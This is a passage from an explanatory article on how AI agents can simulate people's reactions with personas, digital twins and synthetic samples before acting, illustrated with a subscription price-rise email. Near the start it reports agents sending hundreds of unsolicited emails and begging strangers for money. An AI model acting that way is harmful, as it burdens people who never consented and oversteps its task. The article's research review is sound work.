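# Simulating how people will react before an AI agent acts

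## What it means to simulate reactions before acting

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as sending messages or changing settings, rather than only answering questions. Most current agents run on a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Many of an agent's actions affect people, and the success of those actions depends on how the people respond. In a reaction check, the agent tries to predict these responses before it acts by having a language model play the people affected and looking at what the simulated people do.

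AI agents already misjudge how people will react to them. On Christmas Day 2025, the agents in AI Village, a project of the non-profit Sage, had a one-line goal to do random acts of kindness. Simon Willison traced the episode in a blog post and found that they had emailed thank-you notes to strangers, including the programmer Rob Pike. According to AI Village's own account, quoted by It's FOSS in *Co-Creator of Go Language is Rightly Furious Over This Appreciation Email*, the agents sent hundreds of unsolicited emails. They turned to schemes based on consent only after people complained. Koebler (2026), in *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide*, described a later case in which agents emailed people all over the world to beg for money.

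A handful of simulated recipients would probably have flagged the thank-you notes. Cases are harder when people react differently from one another and the proportions matter. In an invented example, a subscription business has 20,000 customers who pay $10 a month, and its agent has to email them about a price rise to $12. The agent has two drafts. Draft A gives the new price and the starting date in three sentences, and draft B adds a paragraph on the reasons. Some customers will accept the rise, some will complain to the support desk, some will cancel and a few will post about it in public. Revenue is $200,000 a month now and would be $240,000 if everybody stayed, so the rise would reduce revenue only if more than one customer in six left.

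### How a language model can play a person

Language models learn to play people early in training. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, point out that the text a model learns to predict is full of people arguing on forums, giving speeches and scheming in novels. In one of their examples, Linda asks David for a job reference while David secretly wants the same job. To continue the story plausibly, a model has to track what each of them wants and knows.

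In their view, post-training, the later stage that turns the text predictor into a helpful and safe assistant, refines one such character and leaves the underlying ability in place. They are unsure how complete this account is, but it would explain why a model that normally answers as a patient assistant can also answer as an irritated subscriber.

To simulate the subscriber, one gives the model a persona (a description of a person) and asks it to answer as that person would. For the price email, the persona might be a 58-year-old who has subscribed for four years, logs in twice a month and has dropped two other subscriptions this year. The email follows, then a question about what this person would do next. With enough of one real person's earlier answers or records, the same technique produces a digital twin, a simulated copy of that individual. *This human study did not involve human subjects*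 (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) mentions survey responses and interview transcripts as typical material.

A persona always fits more than one person. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) explains this with the game of twenty questions. A human player picks an object at the start and sticks to it, but a language model answers without having picked one. It generates each answer to fit the earlier ones, so many objects remain possible until late in the game. Likewise, the description of the 58-year-old subscriber fits a range of people, and a single simulated reply is one draw from that range.

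### The steps of a reaction check

The agent begins by listing candidate actions, here the two drafts and perhaps a third option of delaying the announcement. It then describes the people whom the action affects, which for a business means drawing personas in the same proportions as its real customers. What it wants for each of them is a probability:

P(r | a, x, s)

This is the probability of reaction r given action a, person x and situation s. The situation includes whatever else bears on the reply, such as a competitor's sale or an outage last week. To forecast the whole customer base, the agent averages over N simulated people:

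P(r | a, s) ≈ (1/N) × [P(r | a, x₁, s) + … + P(r | a, x_N, s)]

Simulated reactions are less accurate when the model isn't told whose reactions to simulate. In *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models questions about party preference, immigration, religion and a corporate scandal without describing any respondent. Between 13% and 83% of the simulated answers would have had to change to match the distribution of real people's answers, depending on the model and the question. Describing the respondents reduced this share, but further detail helped less as the descriptions grew longer.

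The next step is to sample responses. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) describes the standard procedure, which is to prompt the model with each persona, treat each reply as one draw, and add up the replies. This procedure can miss variation that the model is able to describe. In one of the paper's tests, a model gave the same answer in all 200 calls, but when asked in a single call to describe the distribution, it correctly gave a 70 to 30 split. An agent should therefore often ask the model for the probabilities directly.

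Sample size also matters, mostly for rare reactions. Wang and colleagues found that their population forecasts stabilized at around 50 to 100 simulated people, and that adding more reduced noise but not bias. That is enough for common answers, but a reaction with a 1% chance has about a 60% chance of not appearing at all in 50 independent draws. If that reaction is a public post, 20,000 subscribers would produce about 200 of them.

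Once the agent has the responses, it scores them. *Anticipating Social Consequences with Distributional World Models* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a seller choosing between two prices. The buyer accepts $90 with probability 0.6 and $80 with probability 0.9, and otherwise walks away. The expected revenue is 0.6 × $90 = $54 or 0.9 × $80 = $72, so the lower price is better. A seller who looked only at the most likely reply would expect the buyer to accept either price, ask for $90, and lose the sale four times in ten.

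The same sum works for the email. Suppose the check produces this forecast, with each customer counted once under the most serious thing they do:

| | Accept | Complain | Cancel | Post in public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft A | 88% | 5% | 6% | 1% |
| Draft B | 90% | 5% | 4% | 1% |

If everyone except the cancellers stays, draft A brings in $225,600 a month and draft B brings in $230,400. A sensible score would also subtract something for complaints and public posts, and somebody has to decide how much.

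After predicting how people will react, the agent acts, revises its plan or asks a human. In the system that Pham and colleagues built, the agent proposes up to four actions, and a small trained model predicts the likely replies to each, with their probabilities and consequences. The system drops any action whose predicted downsides are much greater than those of the action with the fewest, and any action that another matches or beats on every measure. The agent picks from the rest. Considering several possible replies helped. When the researchers kept only the most likely one, the value that customers' agents gained in a simulated marketplace fell from 273 to 244. But language models played everyone in these experiments, including the customers and businesses, and Pham and colleagues say nobody has yet tested the method on people.

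The agent can revise the draft and run the check again, for instance if several simulated customers misread the starting date. Asking a human makes sense when both drafts look bad, or when the forecast changes every time the agent runs it. *From Control to Foresight* (He and Lim, 2026) argues that a person who approves an agent's steps normally sees only the step the agent prefers. It proposes also showing the alternatives, with the simulated consequences of each. For example, the person could compare a flight that has a one-hour connection and a 30% risk of delay with a later one that costs $50 more and avoids the risk. The paper does not test this proposal with an experiment, and it warns that a model's simulated futures can be too optimistic.

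### Five forecasts that are easy to confuse

"How will customers react?" can mean at least five things:

- The average level. What share of subscribers will cancel after draft A?
- The difference between two actions, or treatment effect. How many fewer will cancel after draft B than after draft A? In the forecast above it is two percentage points, or 400 people.
- The ranking. Which draft loses fewer customers, by whatever margin?
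- The spread of answers. How much do customers differ, and how many sit at the angry end?
- One named person's reply. Will this particular subscriber, who has been with the business since 2019, cancel?

Which of these matters depends on the decision. Choosing between the drafts requires only the ranking. Deciding whether to raise the price requires the level, because of the one-in-six threshold. Preparing for a bad day on social media requires the spread, and making a personal discount offer requires the individual reply.

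A simulation can succeed at one of these and fail at another. Suppose that the real cancellation rates would be 6% for draft A and 4% for draft B, and compare three simulations:

| | Draft A | Draft B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real customers | 6% | 4% | |
| Simulation 1 | 12% | 10% | Levels far too high, difference exact |
| Simulation 2 | 5% | 5% | Levels within a point, no difference found |
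| Simulation 3 | 20% | 5% | Ranking right, difference 15 points instead of 2 |

*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) shows with real data that language models can predict people's answers nearly as accurately as regression models but estimate treatment effects much less accurately. Three language models answered in place of each of the 59,508 participants in a climate-psychology experiment across 62 countries. The simulated answers were off by 24 to 26 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 23 to 24 for two ordinary regression models. On treatment effects, the language models were off by about 9 points and the regressions by a little over 4.

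When Li and Ji picked the prompt that brought simulated answers closest to real ones, the error in the treatment effect grew in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. In one of them it rose from 8 points to 44. The three models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) were small and are now old, so errors of this size may not carry over to current ones. But more realistic answers can come with a less accurate treatment effect in newer models too, because the effect is the difference between two sets of answers, and each set can look realistic while the difference is wrong.

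Even a direct test of the difference can be too easy to pass. A common test only requires the simulated effect to fall within a fixed margin of the human effect. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (2026) points out that when the human effect is small, a forecast of no effect may pass, as it did on all four of the paper's registered targets for people's intentions. With a margin of three points, simulation 2 in the table could also pass, even though it is useless for choosing a draft. Predicting rankings and directions is less demanding than predicting the size of an effect. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) recommends using simulated samples for rankings and directions, and human data for effect sizes.

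A simulation can also predict most individuals correctly and still be wrong about the population. If every subscriber has a 94% chance of staying, the best guess for each one is that they will stay. A simulation that guesses this way is right about 94% of subscribers but forecasts no cancellations. Similarly, Wang and colleagues observed that changes that made models more accurate about individuals sometimes moved the simulated population further from the real one.

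Digital twins are the natural tool for predicting how a named person will reply, but their record is mixed. *Mind the Gaps* (2026) reports twins that reached about 88% of the human ceiling for accuracy on individual answers but varied much less than the people they copied. On new kinds of material, the twins' answers correlated only about 0.20 with their humans' answers and moved towards the average. A price rise that a customer has never faced is closer to this second case.

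### Audiences, counterparties and groups

So far each subscriber has read the email alone and answered for themselves. That is an audience, and averaging over personas suits it.

A counterparty is a person or organisation whose choice depends on what it expects the agent to do. Suppose one of the subscribers is a company with 300 accounts. Its purchasing manager may threaten to cancel without meaning it, because suppliers usually offer a discount at that point. The simulation has to include what the manager expects the agent to do next in order to forecast this threat, and the forecast changes if the agent is known for never giving discounts.

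The members of a group influence one another. A customer who would have accepted a new price might cancel after seeing an angry post with a thousand likes. Adding up the reactions of personas simulated separately will miss that cancellation, because another customer caused it. Simulations of groups can also be accurate overall but wrong about individuals. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) found that simulated groups reproduced the overall course of human cooperation, but their members lacked the variety of real people and did not respond to circumstances as people do. Such a simulation may be good enough to forecast the total under familiar conditions, but it is a poor guide to what happens when the agent changes the incentives.

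One email can involve all three kinds of target, so the agent may need to treat the 300-account company and the likely public posters separately from everyone else.

### Where the idea came from

The use of simulated respondents comes from social science. In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) gave the language model GPT-3 thousands of short first-person backstories from participants in American surveys ("Politically, I am a strong Republican") and compared its answers with the participants' own. They coined the term "silicon sample" for the resulting set of simulated respondents. Because internet text over-represents some kinds of people, they took the mix of backstories from a representative survey and used the model only to generate an answer for each backstory. They wrote that this did not mean a model could simulate a specific individual.

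Agent developers arrived at something similar because they needed people to test their products on. A simulated user is a language model that plays the human side of a conversation with an agent. *Interactive Visual Gym* (2026) gives the simulated user a task, a persona and private instructions, and the assistant being tested sees only what the user says. The simulated users in *ARGUS* (2026) follow a scenario and reveal information gradually.

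Looking ahead before acting comes from planning, where a world model predicts what state an action will lead to. *Social World Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extended this from physical surroundings to other people, so that the model also predicts what those people will do and tracks what they believe and want. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (Liu, Arumugam and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 system, Explore-Generate-Simulate, that wrote candidate messages and tried them on simulated audiences.

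Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, finds it hard to see why anyone trusts silicon samples to measure public opinion, which is vague even when one asks real people. Recht has far less trouble with prediction, which can eventually be checked against an outcome, and considers language models excellent at it. A reaction check is a prediction in this sense, because the business can count its cancellations a month after the price email goes out.

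## Building the simulated people

The persona of the 58-year-old subscriber contained only four facts, but the business could have given the model less detail or far more. With no persona, the model answers as whatever respondent it produces by default. A demographic persona adds a dozen or so facts, such as age, sex, education, income and politics. With an interview-based persona, the prompt includes the transcript of a long conversation with a real person. The most detailed kind is a digital twin, made from hundreds of one person's earlier answers.

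Each step up costs more to collect, and the returns are smaller than one might expect.

### Personas made from a few facts

A short persona predicts a simulated person's answers much better than the same facts predict a real person's. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) built 14,000 simulated respondents, each from the recorded attributes of one European Social Survey participant, including country and personal values. They put 15 attitude questions to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini and compared the models' answers with the participants' own. The attributes explained 19% of the variation in the real answers. On the same scale, they explained 62% with Gemini and 47% with GPT-5-mini.

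The simulated answers were close to the typical answer for people with a given profile, but only weakly related to the actual person's answers. The correlation was 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the answers rise and fall together perfectly. The models also relied heavily on whichever attribute was closest in meaning to the question. When the researchers withheld the most influential attribute, the second most influential took its place on 13 of the 15 questions.

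The 58-year-old's two dropped subscriptions are the detail closest in meaning to cancelling, so a model will probably give them too much weight. Suchecki and Florès conclude that simulated respondents like this one are suitable for comparing broad segments of a population, but not for studying differences within a segment.

### Interviews and normalised accuracy

A long interview should give the model more information about the person it simulates. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 Americans for two hours each, using a script written by sociologists that covered people's life stories and views. They put each transcript, about 6,500 words on average, into a prompt and told the model to answer as that person. They tested the model on 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey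 of attitudes and behaviour.

The simulated people picked their human's answer 68.85% of the time, against 27% for random guessing. But people don't always agree with themselves either. When the participants took the survey again two weeks later, they repeated their own answer 81.25% of the time. Normalised accuracy divides the first figure by the second:

normalised accuracy = 68.85% / 81.25% ≈ 0.85

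The claim that AI can copy a person with 85% accuracy comes from this study. It is easy to misread, because the simulated people were still wrong on about three answers in ten. On the measure behind the 85% figure, agents given only demographic facts scored 0.71, and agents given a paragraph that participants had written about themselves scored 0.70. Much of the gain over these agents remained after the researchers deleted 80% of each transcript at random, which gave a score of 0.79.

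Park and colleagues have since rerun the study with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. This time, interviews and long questionnaires did equally well, and combining them added about three percentage points. They also found that the interview transcripts contained the answers to about one in ten survey questions, and enough information to infer the answers to another four in ten. Drawing on the transcripts in this way is a good method of predicting answers, but it works only when the interview covers the subject.

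The results were worse for five economic games that participants had played for real money, such as one in which they decided how much of a sum to share with a stranger. None of the prompted simulations predicted individual choices more closely than guessing the average choice in each game.

### Twins made from 500 answers

The best public test of digital twins uses the dataset from *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions each, over about two and a half hours in total. The questions covered demographics, personality, reasoning ability, attitudes to risk and money, classic experiments on judgement, and whether the person would buy each of 40 products at a given price. To make a twin, the researchers put a participant's answers into the prompt as text.

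On held-back questions, the twins scored 71.72% for accuracy, compared with 81.72% for people repeating their own answers. The ratio of 88% is less impressive than it sounds, because this measure gives partial credit for near misses and random answers scored 59.17%.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, then invited the same people back for 19 new studies. They preregistered all of them, meaning that they fixed the outcomes and the basic analysis in advance. The 164 outcomes included willingness to share a particular article and likelihood of applying for a particular job. Each twin answered the same questions as its human, and the researchers scored accuracy like this:

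accuracy = 1 − (average distance between twin and human / range of the scale)

On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the human answered 5 scores 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. Another measure, calculated for each outcome, is the correlation between the twins' answers and their humans' answers.

| What the model knew | Accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 500 answers (full twin) | 0.748 | 0.197 |
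| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The full twins were not significantly more accurate than personas with 14 demographic facts, and were barely more accurate than a model given no information about the people. Their correlation was higher but still weak, at 0.20. The twins' average answer also differed from the human average by about a third of a standard deviation, which Peng and colleagues equate to the error from surveying about ten people.

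Most of these results come from GPT-4.1, which is now old. The researchers also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, among others, and no setting raised the correlation above 0.23. They identified five ways in which the twins distorted the people they copied:

- Insufficient individuation. Twins were closer to the model's default answers than to their own humans, and their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes.
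- Stereotyping. The answers of full twins were closer to those of demographic personas than to those of the real people.
- Representation bias. Twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics.
- Ideological biases. Twins trusted other people more than their humans did, and were more comfortable with technology such as hiring algorithms.
- Hyper-rationality. Twins knew too many facts and too often chose the answer that a careful reasoner would choose.

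The first two problems are probably fixable in some settings. In the rerun by Park and colleagues, simulations built from both interview and survey data matched the actual person on 73% of answers and matched a generic simulation on 64%. Simulations built from demographics alone matched the person on 61% and the generic simulation on 75%. Richer data did not make the simulations less hyper-rational.

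Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, also got better results than the mega-study. They built twins of 500 participants in a German household survey. The correlation rose from about 0.3 with demographics to as much as 0.59 with more than 700 earlier answers, though the last quarter of those answers added little. The test questions came from the same survey as the persona data and covered the same subjects, which were work, housing, income and health. The mega-study's questions were about new things, and I expect that difference explains much of the gap.

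### Why accurate twins may not know who is who

It may seem odd that accuracy can be 0.75 when the correlation is only 0.20. The reason is that most people give fairly similar answers to most questions, so a prediction near the middle is rarely far off. Here are four invented customers who rate the fairness of the new price from 1 to 7:

| | Real answer | First set of twins | Second set of twins | Average for everyone |
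|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Ben | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Chloe | 5 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Dev | 5 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| Accuracy | | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Correlation | | 0 | 1 | none |

All three predictions are off by one point on average, so they have the same accuracy. The first set of twins can't be used to tell satisfied customers from dissatisfied ones. The second set separates them perfectly, although every answer is one point too high. The last column contains no information about individuals.

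So anyone who sells digital twins as accurate should have to show that the twins beat the last column. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) ran that comparison in *Item-Mean Surrogates* on four public datasets, including Twin-2K-500 and the mega-study. For each question, they predicted that everybody would give the average answer of the other participants. This beat the language model in all four datasets, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. In the mega-study, the average scored 76.91 and the language model scored 75.80.

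The comparison is a little unfair to the model, because the average has to come from people who have already answered the question, and a business with a new email has no such people. But it does show that a high accuracy score is no evidence that a twin reflects anything specific to the person it simulates.

### What richer personas leave out

Ahn and colleagues went on to ask what the models were missing. They split each answer into four parts:

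answer = average answer to the question + the person's general tendency + the person's particular reaction to this question + noise

A person's general tendency is how far above or below average they answer across all questions. Their particular reaction is the part of an answer that this tendency doesn't explain and that recurs when they answer again. For instance, a customer may be relaxed about money in general but hate price rises on things they already pay for.

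Twin-2K-500 had asked the same people some questions twice, about four weeks apart, which made it possible to measure the sources of variation between people on a given question. Noise made up 39% of the variation, general tendency 6%, and people's particular reactions 55%. The language model recovered only about a tenth of the variation from particular reactions, while a person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58%. So these reactions are fairly predictable, but the personas mostly didn't help the model predict them.

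One likely reason is that most of a persona is irrelevant to the question. Five hundred answers about personality and reasoning puzzles may not show how someone feels about a hiring algorithm. The models did far better on ten questions about which policies people supported, where the persona included political views, than on the other 29 questions.

But the models also failed to use some of the information in the records they were given. Ahn and colleagues fitted an ordinary regression to the same records, training it on other participants' answers to each question. In Twin-2K-500, the regression explained about 15% of the differences between people, while the language model explained about 5%.

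The relevance of the persona data matters more than the amount. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, used digital twins to predict people's answers to a personality questionnaire. Twins given only a subset of the persona data closely related to personality did nearly as well as twins given the full record, while twins given only demographics did much worse.

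### Getting an answer out of a persona

The way the agent asks for a reaction also changes the forecast. It can ask for a single number or option, a probability for each option, or a reply in ordinary words that a separate step converts into a score.

Asking a simulated person for a number is the simplest method, but the results can be badly wrong. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier, Rismal and colleagues, 2025), a study by the consultancy PyMC Labs and the consumer-goods company Colgate-Palmolive, used 57 surveys in which 9,300 people had rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to buy proposed personal care products. Real people mostly chose 4 or 5, while simulated shoppers asked for a number mostly chose 3 and almost never chose 1 or 5.

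The researchers therefore let each simulated shopper answer in a sentence or two. A separate model then turned each reply into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and did the same for five reference statements, one for each point on the scale from very unlikely to very likely to buy. The closer a reply's embedding was to a statement's, the more probability that point on the scale received.

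Suppose a reply's similarities to the five statements are 0.60, 0.62, 0.66, 0.72 and 0.70. Short remarks about buying things all have fairly similar embeddings, so the method first subtracts the lowest value, which leaves 0, 0.02, 0.06, 0.12 and 0.10. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0%, 7%, 20%, 40% and 33%, for an average rating of 4.0. The researchers repeated this with six sets of reference statements and averaged the results.

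With GPT-4o, this raised the similarity between simulated and real distributions from 0.26 to 0.88, where 1 means identical. The main result is that the method reached 90% of human test–retest reliability. To measure that reliability, the researchers randomly split the human participants in each survey into two halves and correlated the halves' average ratings of the 57 products. This correlation is roughly the best any prediction could achieve with such noisy data. The correlation between the simulated and human averages was 90% as high.

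The 90% measures how well the method ranks products, relative to how well one group of people predicts another, not the share of answers that were right. Direct ratings scored about 80% on the same measure despite their unrealistic distributions. Conversely, when Maier and colleagues removed all demographic facts from the personas of another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, the distributions looked even more realistic, but the ranking score fell from 92% to 50%.

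The researchers also adjusted the reference statements by hand to suit these same 57 surveys, so I expect a lower figure on new products. In a small separate test, *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (2026) applied the free-text method to 69 cases in eight subject areas. The share of exactly correct scores ranged from 33% to 90% across areas.

Even a perfect copy of these surveys would predict only what people say they will buy. The participants were rating hypothetical products and did not have to buy the ones they rated highly. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that simulated shoppers do not capture real constraints such as budgets and exposure to marketing. *TwinStore* (2026) describes a simulated shop that its developers check against actual purchases, which are a better target. They intend it only for narrowing options before a test with real customers.

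When reactions fall into a few distinct categories, asking the model for the probability of each looks better than having it answer in free text and then classifying the answer. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on political surveys from the United States and Germany, using 32 million simulated answers. Having the model write out a probability for every option consistently matched the answers of groups well. Forcing it to pick one valid option worked best for individuals on most of the surveys. Classifying free text was usually somewhat worse for individuals and took much more computation. The researchers advise against the popular shortcut of reading the answer from the probabilities that the model assigns to its first word. Letting the model reason at length before answering did not consistently help.

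### Personas for the price email

The most useful fact the business can put in a persona is how the customer responded to the last price rise. That is the closest available precedent, and it shows behaviour rather than stated intent. The next most useful facts are those obviously connected to staying or leaving: the customer's plan, how long they have had it, how often they use it, and any complaints about cost. A personality questionnaire or a two-hour interview would be a waste of money for this decision.

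The agent should then ask for the probability that each persona accepts, complains, cancels or posts in public. A few free-text replies are also useful because they may show that people misread the email. One striking detail can dominate the forecast, so the agent should run the check again without the dropped subscriptions and see how much the forecast changes.

The simulation has to beat a baseline that depends on what is being forecast. For the overall cancellation rate, the baseline is the rate after the last price rise, applied to all subscribers. If 5% left then, the baseline forecast is that 1,000 of the 20,000 subscribers will cancel. For predicting which customers will leave, the baseline is an ordinary regression on the company's own records.

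Neither helps the business choose between drafts A and B, because both give the same forecast whichever draft it sends. For that choice, the baseline is to ask the same model, with no persona, which draft will lose fewer customers. If the model picks the better draft from that single question as often as it does with a thousand detailed personas, the business can leave the personas out.

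## Forecasting how an audience will respond to a message or change

The business could run an A/B test, sending each draft to a random half of its subscribers and comparing cancellations to measure the treatment effect of choosing draft B over draft A. Researchers have compared language models' forecasts with the results of hundreds of experiments. The forecasts are good for survey opinions but much less convincing for clicks.

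### Showing both versions to the same people

In a simulated experiment, every persona can read both drafts. The agent asks for the probability of cancelling after each one, takes the difference for each persona, and averages the differences:

effect = (1/N) × [(P(cancel | B, x₁) − P(cancel | A, x₁)) + … + (P(cancel | B, x_N) − P(cancel | A, x_N))]

Here is the calculation with four invented subscribers:

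| | Draft A | Draft B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely logs in | 12% | 8% | −4 points |
| Logs in daily | 1% | 1% | 0 |
| Has complained about cost | 9% | 5% | −4 points |
| Joined last month | 2% | 2% | 0 |
| Average | 6% | 4% | −2 points |

Suppose the agent had instead shown draft A only to the person who rarely logs in and the one who complained, and draft B only to the other two. The averages would have been 10.5% and 1.5%, and most of that nine-point gap would have come from who read which draft. Real experiments need large groups to even out such differences between readers. A simulation can avoid the problem by showing both drafts to everyone, because the model can answer about draft B with no memory of draft A. Hut and Masoero (2026) found in *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?* that showing both versions to every simulated customer made the standard error, the typical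 size of chance errors, about 2.4 times smaller than splitting the customers into two groups did.

The agent also has to decide whether a persona sees the drafts one at a time or side by side. *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation* (Benomar, Perelli and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on 40 marketing tests. When each simulated shopper judged one version at a time, the forecasts got the direction right in 40% to 45% of tests, no better than chance. When shoppers saw both versions in random order and rated each from 1 to 10, the forecasts were right in 75% of tests that measured clicks and 80% of tests that measured subscriptions.

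The side-by-side question gives the better forecast, even though no real shopper sees both versions and the question makes the simulated shopper more like a judge of two designs. The researchers suspect that the model struggles to give consistent scores without something to compare against.

### Opinions in surveys

The main evidence on surveys comes from *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, which Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues published in Nature in 2026. They collected 70 preregistered experiments on nationally representative American samples, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. In such an experiment, some participants might read a text or watch a short video about vaccines, for example, and then answer questions about the topic, while a control group only answers the questions.

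The researchers gave GPT-4 descriptions of hypothetical respondents, along with the messages and survey questions, and had it estimate how those people would respond in each condition. They subtracted the estimated responses in one condition from those in another to get a simulated treatment effect, then compared it with the real one.

The simulated effects correlated strongly with the real effects, and GPT-4 was about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of many people. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024 preprint) reported a correlation of 0.85 on a slightly different archive of 476 effects and 105,165 participants.

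GPT-4's forecasts also correlated highly with the real effects in studies that nobody had published or posted by its training cutoff, which suggests it wasn't just recalling results it had read during training. Miller (2025), in *Social Science Moves In Silico*, quotes Hewitt as saying that many people would have expected the model to fail on these studies. Forecasts from open-weight models, which anyone can download, also correlated highly with the real effects.

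GPT-4's forecasts correlated with the real effects much better than they matched their sizes. According to Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology who wrote about the study, the model's estimates were around twice as large as the real effects. This error doesn't lower the correlation, which stays the same if every forecast is doubled. Bickley also notes that the model's forecasts combined with human ones were more accurate than either alone, and that accuracy was somewhat higher for white and Republican samples.

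Ashokkumar and colleagues then tried a second archive of 15 megastudies with 606 effects. A megastudy tests many treatments in one large experiment, usually measuring the same outcome for each. The correlations were lower than in the first archive but comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

The megastudies are closer to the choice between two emails, because the model has to compare treatments for the same problem. Across 70 experiments on different subjects, a model can do well partly by predicting larger effects on opinions that are easy to shift than on those that hardly move. That helps little in a megastudy, which probably explains some of the drop.

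GPT-4 shows similar strengths and weaknesses in other studies. *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) tested forecasts of a single large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts correlated 0.89 with the actual effects, compared with 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 human experts. For GPT-3.5, the previous model, the correlation was only 0.07.

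In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025) had several models take part in nine experiments on business decisions, such as how much stock to order or what minimum price to set in an auction. The models' results often matched the human results in the direction of the effect and in whether it was statistically significant, but the spread of the models' answers often differed from the spread of people's answers.

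Forecasts are also less reliable when an effect depends on who the person is. *The AI interviewer* cites work by Cui and colleagues, who used GPT-4 to repeat 154 psychology experiments and recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, which are effects that change with some other factor. For example, draft B might calm long-standing subscribers but irritate new ones. An agent that plans to send draft A to one segment and draft B to another is relying on an interaction, so it should trust its forecast less than if it were choosing one draft for everybody.

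Accurate forecasts also help people who want to cause harm. Ashokkumar and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could identify social media posts likely to make people less willing to get a COVID vaccine. Bickley points out that a model may refuse to write such posts but still help someone pick the most harmful ones from an existing set.

### Forecasts by current models

GPT-4 is now several generations old, and newer models are harder to test fairly because their training data includes more of the published experiments and many can search the web. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, avoided both problems by using only papers that first appeared after each model's training cutoff and giving the models no web access.

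Vivalt had each model read the researchers' public plan for a study and forecast the effects directly, without using personas. One question was how a set of pricing schemes would change the share of a shop's visitors who bought something. The full sample had 1,459 such questions from 36 papers, nearly all of which reported randomised experiments. The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, answered the 862 questions from the 21 papers that had come out since May 2026.

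Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how much people differ on an outcome. For a yes-or-no outcome such as cancelling, at a rate of 6%, it is:

√(0.06 × 0.94) ≈ 0.24, or 24 percentage points

An error of 0.053 standard deviations is therefore about 1.3 percentage points of cancellations. That is impressively accurate for a forecast made without any data from the experiment, but the error is more than half of the two-point difference between drafts A and B.

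Vivalt compared the forecasts with two simple rules, one that always predicts no effect and one that predicts the average effect in all the other papers. Astra's mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for the no-effect rule and 0.035 for the average-effect rule.

Current models' forecasts are also less exaggerated. Vivalt fitted a line predicting the real effects from the forecasts, and its slope was between 0.86 and 0.90 for the three newest models. When one forecast is 1 point larger than another, the real effect is nearly 0.9 points larger on average. Forecasts that were always double the real effect would give a slope of 0.5.

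The models also estimated their own uncertainty fairly well. Vivalt asked each one for a range that should contain the result 80% of the time. For five of the six models, the range contained it between 75% and 83% of the time, and wider ranges went with larger errors. For the oldest model, GPT-5.1, the figure was only 65%. An agent can use such a range directly. If it runs from "draft B loses 3 points fewer" to "draft B loses 1 point more", the agent can't be sure which draft is better.

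These results may slightly overstate the models' accuracy. Vivalt could only use effects that a study's plan described clearly and its paper later reported, and such studies may be the easiest to forecast. Vivalt kept about a tenth of the 14,103 questions drawn from the plans. Forecasts tended to be more accurate when the plans were longer, which suggests that an agent should describe the planned change and its circumstances in full.

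An earlier project by Chen and colleagues used a model to predict the outcomes of economics field experiments, which test people in their everyday surroundings. *The AI interviewer* reports that the predictions were about 78% accurate across 276 experiments, and that complex social issues were among the harder cases. The experiments came from well-known published work, so some of the results may have been in the model's training data. Vivalt's newer papers are better evidence on that point.

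### Clicks and sign-ups

Amazon researchers Hut and Masoero asked whether simulated customers could predict the results of 67 past marketing tests on a large e-commerce service. Each test compared two versions of a piece of marketing that differed in text, images or layout, and measured the share of people who clicked.

For each test, the researchers drew 1,000 of the real customers who had taken part and gave a general-purpose model each one's behavioural profile. Their example is a 35-year-old frequent shopper who likes electronics. The simulated shopper sees one banner offering free shipping on orders over $25 and another offering members 20% off, and says whether they would click on each.

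The simulation got the direction right in 70% of tests. That sounds useful until one compares it with what other methods would have scored:

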